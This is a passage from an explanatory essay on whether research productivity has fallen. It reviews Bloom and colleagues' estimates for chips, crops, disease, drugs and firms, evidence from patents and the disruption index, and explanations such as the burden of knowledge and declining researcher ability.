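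In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that the same number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues don't believe it either, and say their calculation is only meant to show how fragile the estimate is. The economist Matt Clancy points out in What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that if the whole 18-fold rise came from counting researchers who weren't working on density, the share of chip research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%. The patent weights suggest that it fell by more than half, but not nearly that far. So research productivity in chips almost certainly fell, but the 18-fold estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

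The measured fall may also understate how much harder chip research has become. Chip designers benefit from advances in materials and software that other industries paid for, which makes their research look more productive than it would on its own.

### Crops

Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat are useful tests of research productivity because the products have changed so little. An ear of corn, unlike a telephone, is much the same today as it was in 1969. Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the growth in yield per acre, and exclude research on machinery, farm management and storage from their measure of research effort.

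Corn and soybeans follow the same pattern as chips. Research effort rose about 6-fold on the broad count and more than 20-fold on the narrow one, without a matching rise in yield growth. For corn, β is 4.5 or 7.2 depending on the count, even though the yields are the same in both cases.

In cotton, unlike the other crops, research productivity rose by 1.3% a year over four decades when the count includes research on protecting crops, and β is negative. On the narrow count it fell, but more slowly than in the other crops. Clancy notes that cotton and wheat both had long spells in which a roughly constant research effort kept yields growing steadily. The fully endogenous models predict this pattern, so they fit some crops in some periods.

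Guzey and colleagues raise two objections to the crop figures. One is that the Bloom team measure yield growth in percentages, even though yields have risen by a roughly constant amount each year and the team measured gains in life expectancy in absolute terms. For corn, this choice affects the size of the fall in productivity but not its direction. On the broad count, productivity fell about 12-fold in percentage terms, and would have fallen about 7-fold if each idea added a fixed number of bushels.

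The other objection is that weeds and pests evolve. If each herbicide works for only ten years, researchers have to invent a new one every decade just to stop yields from falling. They could be as inventive as ever without raising yields. This would weaken the claim that researchers have fewer ideas, but not the claim that growth in yields takes more research, because the replacement herbicides don't raise yields.

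Some crop research has aims other than raising yields, such as reducing the need for pesticides or helping plants survive a drought. Clancy accepts that this makes research look less productive than it is. But to explain the whole result for corn, the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe.

### Cancer and heart disease

For diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life that falling death rates save. They had no good data on research spending for each disease, so they counted scientific publications and, separately, clinical trials. In the published paper, research productivity for cancer and heart disease fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3.

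That range is so wide mainly because publications and trials are poor substitutes for spending as measures of research effort. Publications are normally a result of research, and economists often use them to measure its output. If scientists now write more papers for the same amount of work, counting papers exaggerates the growth of effort and makes research look less productive. Counting trials leaves out laboratory work and may treat a trial with fifty patients the same as one with ten thousand. For heart disease, research productivity halves every 19 years when effort is measured by publications and every 10 years when it is measured by trials. For all cancers, it hardly falls when effort is measured by publications.

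In cancer research, the years of life saved per unit of research also rose before falling. The rise was substantial between 1975 and the mid-1980s, both for breast cancer and for cancer as a whole. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first and harder later. A single β cannot describe such a field, and an estimate that starts near the peak will show a steeper decline than one that includes the earlier rise.

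Guzey and colleagues found another inconsistency in the code. For heart disease, the Bloom team use the death rate in the whole population, so researchers get credit when fewer people fall ill. For cancer, they use five-year survival among people who already have the disease, so prevention doesn't count. According to a note in the code, one of the team chose this measure after finding that breast cancer deaths had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because fewer people were dying of other things first. The reason is sensible, but the cancer and heart disease figures still measure different things. Five-year survival is also flawed because it improves when screening finds tumours earlier, even if patients die at the same age as before.

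The result for cancer also depends on how many ideas an extra year of life is assumed to take. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each extra year takes proportionally more ideas than the last, cancer research became 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006. The original estimate was a 1.2-fold fall, which is small enough that its sign is easily reversed.

### New drugs

Output is simpler to count in drug research. One measure is the number of new molecular entities, or drugs whose active ingredient is new to the US market, that US regulators approve each year. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2015, while approvals per unit of effort fell 5-fold. That ratio had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

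In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and three co-authors had found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. They found a steeper decline than the Bloom team did, partly because they adjusted spending for general inflation instead of wages, and partly because their data begin twenty years earlier and end before most of the recovery.

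Scannell and co-authors doubted that researchers had simply run out of drugs to discover. They put more weight on four other causes:

- A new drug has to beat every good drug that already exists, including those that have become cheap generics.
- Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal.
- Companies tended to add staff and money without much check on whether it helped.
- The industry put too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target.

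The obstacle posed by existing drugs is close to the one in Kortum's model, where the record gets harder to beat. The other obstacles concern rules and management, which could in principle improve.

The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Scannell and different co-authors credited much of the turnaround to better information about which candidates would work, including evidence from human genetics. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases, which accounted for 26 of the 50 approvals in 2024. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller, and each drug helps fewer people, so the number of approvals probably overstates the recovery in medical value.

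Estimates of the cost of a new drug don't show a clear recovery. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen put it at $2.6 billion in 2016, in 2013 dollars, compared with about $1 billion in their 2003 study. Both figures include the cost of failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Wouters, McKee and Luyten used companies' public accounts for drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, and found a lower average of $1.3 billion and a median just under $1 billion. The two teams studied different companies, so the gap doesn't mean that costs fell. Deloitte's estimate for large drug companies in 2024 was $2.2 billion.

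### Listed companies

Chips, crops and diseases may not be typical of the economy. Bloom and colleagues chose cases where they could match a measure of progress with the research behind it. They considered the price of light but could not add up all the research on generators, bulbs and LEDs that had made light cheaper. They also left out gene sequencing, partly because better chips accounted for so much of the fall in its cost. Guzey and colleagues find it inconsistent to exclude gene sequencing for this reason but include chips, since chipmakers depend on computers too.

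Case studies can miss new topics opening up while old ones fade, as has happened in economics. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of publications rises, peaks and then falls, while the discipline's total output keeps growing. These article counts do not show whether each economist has as many ideas as before.

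Bloom and colleagues also studied a broader sample of publicly traded US companies, starting with 15,128 that reported research spending after 1980. They had no direct measure of a company's ideas, so they used its growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. Measured by sales growth, research productivity fell 3.9-fold in the companies they could compare across two decades, 9.2-fold across three decades and 40-fold across four, though the four-decade group has only 149 companies. Research productivity rose in about 22% of the companies in the two-decade group.

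The main sample leaves out any decade in which a company shrank, because innovation does not cause negative growth. But failed research may be one reason a company shrinks, and selecting companies by their results can distort an average. Bloom and colleagues tested this by keeping the shrinking companies and setting any growth below 1% a year to 1%. This increased the three-decade sample from 469 to 986 companies and reduced the measured fall in research productivity from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold. When they also capped growth for an equal number of the fastest-growing companies, the fall was 6-fold, which suggests that the selection exaggerates the decline but does not explain all of it.

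Two other problems are harder to fix. Companies often list their shares while growing fast and slow down as they mature, so a company's sales growth per researcher tends to fall with age even if research in general is as productive as ever. Companies also compete for the same customers, so if every carmaker doubled its research, they could not all double their sales growth unless people bought far more cars. The company data are therefore the least convincing part of the paper on their own, and Clancy also finds them persuasive only alongside the other evidence.

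### Other countries

In 2020, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the company analysis for Germany and China. What's New Under the Sun reports that research productivity, measured by sales growth per effective researcher, fell at a similar rate in Germany and the United States and much faster in China. One advantage of the German sample over the American one is that it represents companies that do research in general, not only listed ones.

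The Chinese figures are harder to interpret because China's companies started with very little formal research and grew quickly by adopting existing foreign technology. As they built laboratories and the easy gains from catching up ran out, sales growth per researcher would have dropped steeply even if new ideas were no harder to find. So the German result is better evidence that the American decline is not due to some peculiarity of the United States.

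Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019), whose work Clancy also reviews, used TFP instead of sales. Between 1996 and 2015, research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five countries they studied: Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In information services the results were mixed, and German research was more productive in 2006–2015 than in the previous decade. Research productivity also rose in some Japanese industries and fell in others, and their overall decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Twenty years is a short period for such a comparison, and its later years include the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, which held down TFP for reasons unrelated to research.

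### How certain is β?

The value of 3.1 is less precise than it looks because it comes from little more than dividing one long-run average by another. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It works best when effort and technology have both grown at steady rates for a long time, and it can mislead when λ, the return to parallel effort, is low.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so they attribute the whole decline to the rising level of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues also tried as a check. This attributes some of the decline to researchers getting in each other's way and lowers β for the US economy from 3.1 to just under 2.5. Earlier estimates by other economists are consistent with this. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira that pool many such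 studies. One finds only weak diminishing returns over time, and the other finds fairly strong diminishing returns to parallel effort.

In the extreme case, crowding explains the whole decline in research productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an equation in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers and not at all on the level of technology. Each additional researcher then contributes less than the one before, but a constant number can keep growth going forever. The equation does not fit the American record well, because it implies that growth should have risen with research effort, and growth fell. The cause of the decline matters for forecasts because, if research effort is held constant, growth suffers little when crowding is the main cause but fades when the rising level of technology is.

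The two are hard to separate in the data, because research effort and technology have both risen fairly smoothly for decades. Erdil and colleagues often could not find any measure of research effort that predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect at all (a λ of zero). Their analysis of US TFP doesn't particularly support the idea that growth in the number of researchers drives it. Research could still matter, since TFP is noisy and research may take many years to affect it. But the US figure of 3.1 assumes that the idea production function is right, so it isn't evidence for the function.

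## What patents and citations show over the long run

Bloom and colleagues mostly compared research effort with its eventual results, such as bigger harvests or higher sales, rather than with a count of ideas. Patents are the only such count that covers most industries and goes back to the nineteenth century, but their number depends on law, patent office budgets and company strategy as well as on invention.

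### What a patent count measures

A firm applies for a patent when it expects the patent to be worth more than the cost of getting it and of telling competitors how the invention works. It may therefore patent an invention in one decade and keep a similar one secret in the next. Economists use the term "propensity to patent" for the share of inventions that firms patent. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches 1990) reports that small companies take out more patents per research dollar than large ones. That doesn't prove small companies are more inventive, because they may depend on their patents for survival, and much of their research never appears in a budget.

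Patent offices also affect how many patents are granted. Until the mid-1970s France granted more than 90% of applications, while Germany granted about 35% and the United States about two-thirds. US grants fell through most of the 1970s, which fed the suspicion that inventors were running out of opportunities. But Griliches found that applications had hardly fallen. The Patent Office had fewer examiners, and in 1979 it lacked the money to print patents it had already approved.

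The biggest difficulty with patent counts is that most patents are worth almost nothing and a few are worth a great deal. In a 1957 survey, owners of US patents from 1938, 1948 and 1952 reported an average gain of about $112,000, but the median was zero or less. Later estimates, based on which European patents their owners paid to renew, put half of the total value in 5% to 10% of patents. A 10% drop in patenting could therefore mean that invention has slowed by a tenth, or only that firms have stopped patenting trivial inventions.

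By Griliches's rough reckoning, patented inventions account for at most a quarter of TFP growth.

### Why patents per researcher fell

Patent applications by US inventors peaked in the late 1920s, fell during the Depression and stayed roughly flat for decades after the Second World War, while research budgets kept growing. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reports that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades in which patenting barely changed. The pattern was similar in other countries, except Japan. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) reports no trend between 1952 and 1990 in the patents that France, Germany and Britain granted to their own residents.

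Kortum considers three reasons why patents per researcher fell. Patentable inventions may have become harder to find. They may have become more valuable, so that firms would spend more to get each one. Or firms may have been patenting a smaller share of their inventions.

In Kortum's search model, described earlier, patentable ideas become harder to find but more valuable. Researchers can patent only techniques that improve on the best existing one, so each patent takes more research than the last. The extra research is still worth paying for because a better technique is worth more in a bigger economy. If each patent improves on the previous best by the same percentage on average, a constant flow of patents produces constant TFP growth, but research has to keep expanding to maintain that flow. The model therefore explains the trends in research, patents and TFP together. However, when Kortum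 chooses parameters that also match US research spending, industrial research accounts for only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

Griliches thought it more likely that the meaning of a patent had changed, or, as the survey puts it, "that the yardstick shrank". In the late 1930s the courts turned against corporate patents, and later the Patent Office took longer to process applications. Rising wages also made the paperwork more expensive, which discouraged independent inventors in particular. Griliches calculated that a shift towards industries that seldom patent would have cut patents per research dollar by only 3% between 1957 and 1976.

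The renewal studies seem to support Griliches. Between 1965 and 1975 the number of patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany, but the average patent became more valuable. The total value of patents per scientist held steady in Britain and Germany and fell only slightly in France. But much the same result is predicted by Kortum's model, in which the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding one. A patent can become more valuable because its market has grown, even if the idea behind it is no better.

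Surveys of research managers conflict on whether firms patent less than they used to. Kortum cites two that found no decline in the propensity to patent. Wilson (2003), in *Are We Running out of New Ideas?*, cites surveys of US laboratories in which managers rated patents as less effective protection in 1994 than in 1983.

From 1953 to 2000, according to Wilson, US research spending per head grew 3.7% a year after inflation, while patents per head grew 1.7%. Patents per research dollar fell by about 60%, even though a 1982 law should have raised them by sending all patent appeals to a single court with a reputation for favouring patent holders. Wilson suggests that better patents may have made up for this fall, because the number of earlier patents cited by the average patent grew 3.3% a year between 1975 and 1999, and every citation made is also a citation received. But this could equally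 mean that inventors and examiners had started to cite more freely.

Earlier alarms about patent counts are a reason to interpret them cautiously. In 1935 the sociologist Robert Merton suspected from patent counts that technical progress was slowing, and in 1952 Alfred Stafford asked whether the rate of invention was declining. Stafford was writing early in the fastest period of postwar US TFP growth.

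*The Creativity Decline* (Kalyani 2024) finds that US patents per head doubled between 1981 and 2015. In Census data that include unlisted companies, patents per research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that ideas became easier to find during decades of mostly slow TFP growth. Economists have therefore tried to separate important patents from trivial ones.

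### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

Researchers usually judge a patent's importance by its citations, but the US Patent Office has recorded these consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had received 10 recorded citations by 2018, the earliest in 1956. To compare inventions over a longer period, *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) uses the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010.

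Their method gives most weight to terms that a patent uses often and that earlier patents rarely used. It then gives each pair of patents a similarity score between 0 (no terms in common) and 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). A patent's importance is

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

where each similarity is a sum over all the patents in those years. A high score means that a patent was unlike earlier ones and that later ones resembled it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which then became common. A General Motors patent of 1990 for an alternating-current ignition also resembles many later patents, but it resembles many earlier ones too, so it does not get a high score.

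To allow for changes in language, Kelly and colleagues subtract the year's average from each patent's score. They call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs and count them per head of population. The count is high from 1870 to 1880, when inventors developed the telephone and electric light; from 1920 to 1935, when chemicals and plastics advanced; and from 1985 until the data end, with advances in computing, genetics and telecommunications.

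As a check, they compiled a list of about 250 famous patents. On average, these scored higher than 74% of all patents, compared with 54% when ranked by citations. Most of that advantage comes from comparing patents from different periods, since the figures are 78% and 75% after subtracting yearly averages. The method also badly underrates some important patents, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

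Because the yearly average is subtracted, the index cannot show whether the typical patent has become better or worse. If scores were spread in the same way every year, a tenth of each year's patents would count as breakthroughs, and the index would follow the number of patents. The wave after 1985 is therefore hard to interpret, because patents per head also rose sharply then. Kelly and colleagues warn that a rush to patent in one field, such as software, can make its patents look influential. The two earlier waves are more convincing, since patents per head were roughly flat between 1870 and 1930.

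### New technical terms

Kalyani measures how new a patent was when its inventor applied, regardless of whether anyone later built on it. The method takes two-word terms from 4.9 million patents filed by US inventors between 1930 and 2016 and discards any terms that appear in ordinary English writing from before 1900. A patent's creativity is the share of its remaining terms that no patent had used in the previous five years. The average patent has 616 technical terms, of which 47 are new.

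The average patent's creativity hardly changed until 1980, then fell by 47% between 1981 and 2015. Patents per head doubled over the same years, so new terminology per head stayed about the same. According to Jones's figures, US research employment grew about 2.7-fold in that time, while the population grew by about 40%. These numbers imply that new terminology per researcher fell by almost half.

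Part of this decline may be mechanical, because the more patents inventors file, the more likely it is that one of them has already used a given term. Patents per head fell by 44.5% between 1930 and 1980, but the population grew, so the total filed each year was about the same at both dates. Creativity was flat over that period. By 2015 the total had nearly tripled, and creativity had fallen. This is roughly what one would expect if inventors were as original as before but more of them were drawing on the same vocabulary.

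Comparisons between companies avoid this problem, and they show that new terms do measure something useful. Kalyani labels the top 10% of patents creative and the rest derivative. Among listed manufacturers from 1951 to 2015, a company's productivity grew about 0.15 percentage points faster for each creative patent it filed, while derivative patents made no difference. The effect was about the same size in 1950–73, 1974–93 and 1994–2015, so creative patents don't seem to have lost their value.

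The average influence of patents has risen in recent decades by Kelly and colleagues' measure, while their creativity has fallen by Kalyani's measure. Both can be true if, for example, thousands of firms patent small variations on the same software, because each patent then resembles many later ones even though few of them contain anything new.

### The disruption index

Citations can also show whether an invention replaced earlier work or added to it. After the jet engine, for example, an aircraft designer might stop citing patents on propellers. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this idea into the disruption index, or CD index, in 2017. It sorts later patents into those that cite only the new patent (N), those that cite both the new patent and something on its reference list (B), and those that cite only its references (R):

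CD = (N − B) ÷ (N + B + R)

The index runs from −1, when every later patent that cites the patent also cites its predecessors, to 1, when none do. Most studies count citations over the five years after publication.

Suppose a patent for a new bicycle brake cites patents for two older brakes. Over the next five years, five patents cite only the new brake, two cite it along with an older one, and three cite only the older ones. The index is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3. The table shows how this brake's index would change if the records or citation habits were different.

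| Case | New only (N) | Both (B) | Old only (R) | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| The database has lost the new patent's references | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two later inventors add an older brake to their lists | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.10 |
| Ten more patents cite only the older brakes | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2010. The average score fell steeply in every broad field. For papers in the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010, and in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. For patents on drugs and medicine it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010, and for computers and communications from 0.30 to 0.06. The drop was fastest in the early years, and for patents it began to level off between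 2000 and 2005.

The decline also appeared in four other databases of papers, in leading journals and among Nobel-winning discoveries. Titles also shifted from verbs of creation and discovery, such as "produce" and "determine", towards "improve" and "enhance". Park, Leahey and Funk doubted that researchers had used up the easy discoveries, because the decline was similar across fields and different fields would probably have run out at different times. They gave more weight to the explanation that scientists were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

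### Missing references and longer lists

The most damaging criticism is that the records are incomplete. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, point out that any cited work with no recorded references automatically scores 1, as in the table's second row. They looked up the originals of a random sample of 100 such papers and patents, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references, which the databases had missed. If older records have more of these gaps, early science will look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed the records without references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

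In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park and colleagues (2025) reply that the decline remains statistically significant when a regression controls for missing references. But with millions of papers, even a tiny trend is statistically significant, and the remaining decline between 1945 and 1969 is only 0.013. In the same regression, a paper with no recorded references scores 0.69 higher than it otherwise would.

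In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature, the three authors from 2023 and two others defend the size of the remaining decline. They say that the fall equals the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner, and that the regressions run by Holst and colleagues also contain a significant decline. The Nobel comparison is less persuasive because the index does not reliably separate prize-winning work from ordinary work by a wide margin. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave chemists and physicists a practical way to calculate electronic structure and contributed to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22, while James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62.

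Patent data have a further gap because the machine-readable records begin in 1976. If a patent from 1980 cites one from 1970, the older patent is missing from the database, and the newer one looks more disruptive than it was. This inflates scores most in the early years, when Park, Leahey and Funk found the steepest fall. In 2024, Macher and colleagues added the missing references, along with patent applications. Wu and colleagues summarise the result as a decline that persists but is smaller, with the number of highly disruptive patents recovering after 2008, especially in information technology.

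Reference lists have also grown longer. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) argues that longer lists push the index towards zero regardless of any change in science itself. An author who lists sixty sources instead of twenty is more likely to cite a paper's predecessors along with the paper itself. Longer lists also mean that more later papers cite only the predecessors. The last two rows of the table show both effects.

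Park, Leahey and Funk had tested for this in 2023. They adjusted the index for the length of reference lists and still found a decline. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the years involved and the number of citations each work made and received. The real citations produced lower scores than the shuffled ones, and the gap widened over time. The scores should have been equally low if longer lists alone explained the trend. This is decent evidence that citation inflation does not fully explain the decline, but the shuffle does not correct for missing references, because a record without references still has none afterwards.

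In a later analysis of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen's group found only noise after similar adjustments. Wu and colleagues object that the analysis starts after the steepest decline and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations. Their objection is fair for the long-run trend, but disruptiveness may still have hardly changed since the mid-1990s, and the recent trend matters more for forecasts than what happened in the 1950s.

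### The 2026 inventory and the case of AI

Wu and colleagues list 105 studies with some evidence on whether disruptiveness has changed, and report that a large majority found a decline. They found most of the studies by searching for work that cites four well-known papers on the subject, including the 2023 paper. The list contains less independent evidence than its length suggests, because dozens of the studies analyse the same few databases and so share any gaps in the records. It even counts critics such as Holst and colleagues as finding a decline.

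Studies that do not use citations are more informative. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. James Bessen found that a leading company is now less than half as likely to lose its place to a rival as in the late 1990s, although this may reflect competition more than invention. The inventory also includes 4,114 car models, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. These show that the pattern is not unique to citation data, but they are weak evidence about research, because early members of any collection have few predecessors to resemble and so tend to look original.

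The exceptions to the decline are mostly in young or fast-changing fields. Disruptiveness has risen in fetal surgery, for example, and economics papers that use machine learning became more disruptive after 2010. Wu and colleagues argue that a flaw in the index would have produced the same decline everywhere. But a young field also has less earlier work to cite, which by itself can raise its disruptiveness scores.

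The findings for AI conflict. Tang and colleagues examined 646,100 AI papers and found that disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose as deep learning, the method behind most current AI, took over the field. Cao and Cai examined AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and found that disruptiveness had declined noticeably over the last two decades in nearly every branch. Papers and patents may really have moved in different directions, since companies often patent applications of a method that someone else published. Neither study includes the large language models released since 2020, so both provide little evidence about AI research today.

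### A falling average with a steady number of breakthroughs

Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. The average disruption score can fall a long way without any drop in the number of breakthroughs. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 papers a year score 0.8 and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.08. If the total rises to 10,000 and 100 papers still score 0.8, the average drops to 0.008. Science still has as many breakthroughs each year, and some of the 9,000 additional papers are useful.

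Whether research has become less productive in this example depends on where the extra papers came from. If there are ten times as many researchers, each breakthrough takes ten times as much effort as before. This resembles Kortum's model, in which growing research effort yields a constant flow of patents. If the same researchers publish ten times as often, a breakthrough takes no more effort than before. The index cannot distinguish between these cases because it does not measure research effort.

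The steady number of highly disruptive works is also less certain than it looks, because every record with missing references scores exactly 1 and is counted among them. If the databases contain fewer such records for recent years, the number of real breakthroughs may have risen.

Even a real fall in disruptiveness need not slow economic growth. Chip density kept doubling about every two years while engineers refined existing technology, and a patent on such a refinement would normally cite its predecessors and score low on disruptiveness.

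## Why more research may yield less growth

Economists agree that research effort has grown much faster than its results, but disagree about why. In *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, an essay in the newsletter Macroscience, Ritter (2026) argues that at least one part of the pipeline from research spending to productivity growth has broken. Many economists think that discoveries have become harder to make. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appears to blame federal funding agencies and universities. Others blame the markets that turn inventions into products.

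The outlook for growth depends on why research productivity has fallen. If the remaining discoveries are harder, continued growth will require a research effort that keeps expanding. If the research workforce has grown so fast that its average ability has dropped, productivity will stop falling for that reason once the expansion ends. If funding rules are the problem, governments can change them.

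A good explanation also has to be big enough to account for the eightfold fall in US research productivity between the 1960s and the 2000s. Wasting a tenth of every researcher's time would explain very little of that fall.

### The easiest discoveries come first

One theory is that researchers solve the problems they can and leave the harder ones to their successors. In an interview for Marketplace's *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows* (2023), Russell Funk, who helped create the disruption index, illustrated the theory with the electron, which can be discovered only once.

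Old discoveries also help with new ones, as when a biologist uses a gene sequencer. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, describe these two effects as "fishing out" and standing on the shoulders of giants. Romer's equation assumes that this help grows in proportion to technology. If it grows more slowly, ideas can get harder to find, in economists' sense, even while old knowledge helps more than it hinders.

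The best evidence comes from single fields, such as chip engineering, where engineers have pursued the same goal for decades at a rising cost. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find that US firms produced a surge of breakthrough patents in the late 1980s and 1990s, when personal computers and the internet were new, followed by a steep drop. Breakthroughs were rising again by 2011, when the data end, perhaps because firms were building computing into other products. Fort and colleagues also cite a 2025 drug study by Teng, which finds that chemists now discover new functional groups (the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties) less often but have made up for it by combining known ones in new drugs.

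This evidence weakens the most pessimistic version of the argument. Research in individual fields becomes less productive over time, but new fields open. Growth in the whole economy depends on how quickly they open compared with how quickly research expands, and nobody knows how many are left.

Funk doubts this theory because disruption scores fell in nearly every field at once. This objection is weaker for research productivity, which fell unevenly. When research on crop protection is counted, for example, research productivity fell steeply in corn but rose in cotton.

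A bigger problem is that economists rarely observe how hard a discovery was to make. They infer it from research and growth figures that every other explanation below could also account for.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) called his version of the argument the burden of knowledge. It is easier to test because it makes predictions about inventors' careers. Newcomers have to learn what earlier researchers found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study longer or master a narrower area. Narrow specialists need colleagues from other specialities to complete a project, so teams grow.

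In a 2009 paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones tested these predictions on US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents, and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also specialised more and collaborated more in fields with more prior knowledge to learn. In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones found that the average age at which they did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

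The later start takes up only a small part of a career. If the age at first invention rose by 0.6 years per decade, it would rise by about two and a half years over four decades, which is 7% of a 35-year career. Ritter makes a similar objection, that the number of people actively doing R&D has grown a great deal even after a discount for longer training.

Larger teams could matter more. Team size grows 17% a decade, so it nearly doubles in forty years. If inventions are no better than before but each takes twice as many people, output per inventor halves. That would account for a substantial part of an eightfold fall, but far from all of it.

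But teams may have grown for other reasons, such as email and cheaper travel, and larger teams may produce better inventions. In *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026) studied nearly 500,000 economics publications and working papers since 1886 and found that collaboration between institutions declined through the twentieth century and rose in the twenty-first. Economists accumulated knowledge throughout, so the burden of knowledge can't be the only influence on how they collaborate.

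### A larger workforce may be a less able one

The share of the US labour force that works in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were mostly doing it already then, later recruits will be weaker on average.

Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their pay. In a US survey that follows graduates over time, people who left research had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, while people who moved into research had been earning more than other graduates in their old line of work. Both findings suggest that someone nearly indifferent between research and other work is less able than the typical researcher. Ekerdt and Wu combine them with the widening spread of pay since 1960 and estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

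They attribute this fall to the expansion of college education, which has made graduates as a whole much less select. Selection of researchers from among graduates has become only slightly stricter, as researchers are a smaller share of graduates than they were in 1960.

In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that doesn't depend on pay. They compare two surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower aptitude scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores did not change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for patent year. Ekerdt and Wu note that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this gap, because inventors may take longer to become productive.

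Similarly, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially when a 2002 policy created more places.

#### Does dividing by wages already correct for this?

Dividing research spending by graduate pay, as Bloom and colleagues do, adjusts for talent only if weaker researchers earn less than the average graduate.

Suppose 100 researchers each earn $100,000, the same as the average graduate. Decades later there are 300 researchers with half the ability, and the pay for a given level of ability has doubled. Each researcher still earns $100,000, so the total wage bill is $30 million. If the average graduate is as able as before, that graduate now earns $200,000. Dividing the wage bill by this salary gives 150 effective researchers, which is correct because 300 people with half the ability are equivalent to 150 of the original researchers. But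 if the average graduate's ability has also halved, that graduate earns only $100,000, and the same calculation gives 300, twice the true figure.

Ekerdt and Wu attribute the fall in ability to the expansion of college, so dividing by graduate pay probably misses most of that fall. If it misses all of it, research productivity has fallen about fourfold since the 1960s rather than eightfold.

The Bloom team's check, which used GDP per person in place of graduate pay, can't rule out a large fall in ability. It assumes that pay for a given ability has risen in line with average income. That assumption would be wrong if graduates' ability fell while their average pay kept up with income, because pay for a given ability would then have risen faster than income.

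If recruits' lower ability explains part of the decline in research productivity, the rising level of technology explains less of it, and β is smaller. With this correction, Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth would be 1.85 times as high as the usual method predicts, or about half a percentage point a year higher in Charles Jones's 1995 model. Weaker recruits slow growth only temporarily, because average ability stops falling once the share of the workforce in research stops rising.

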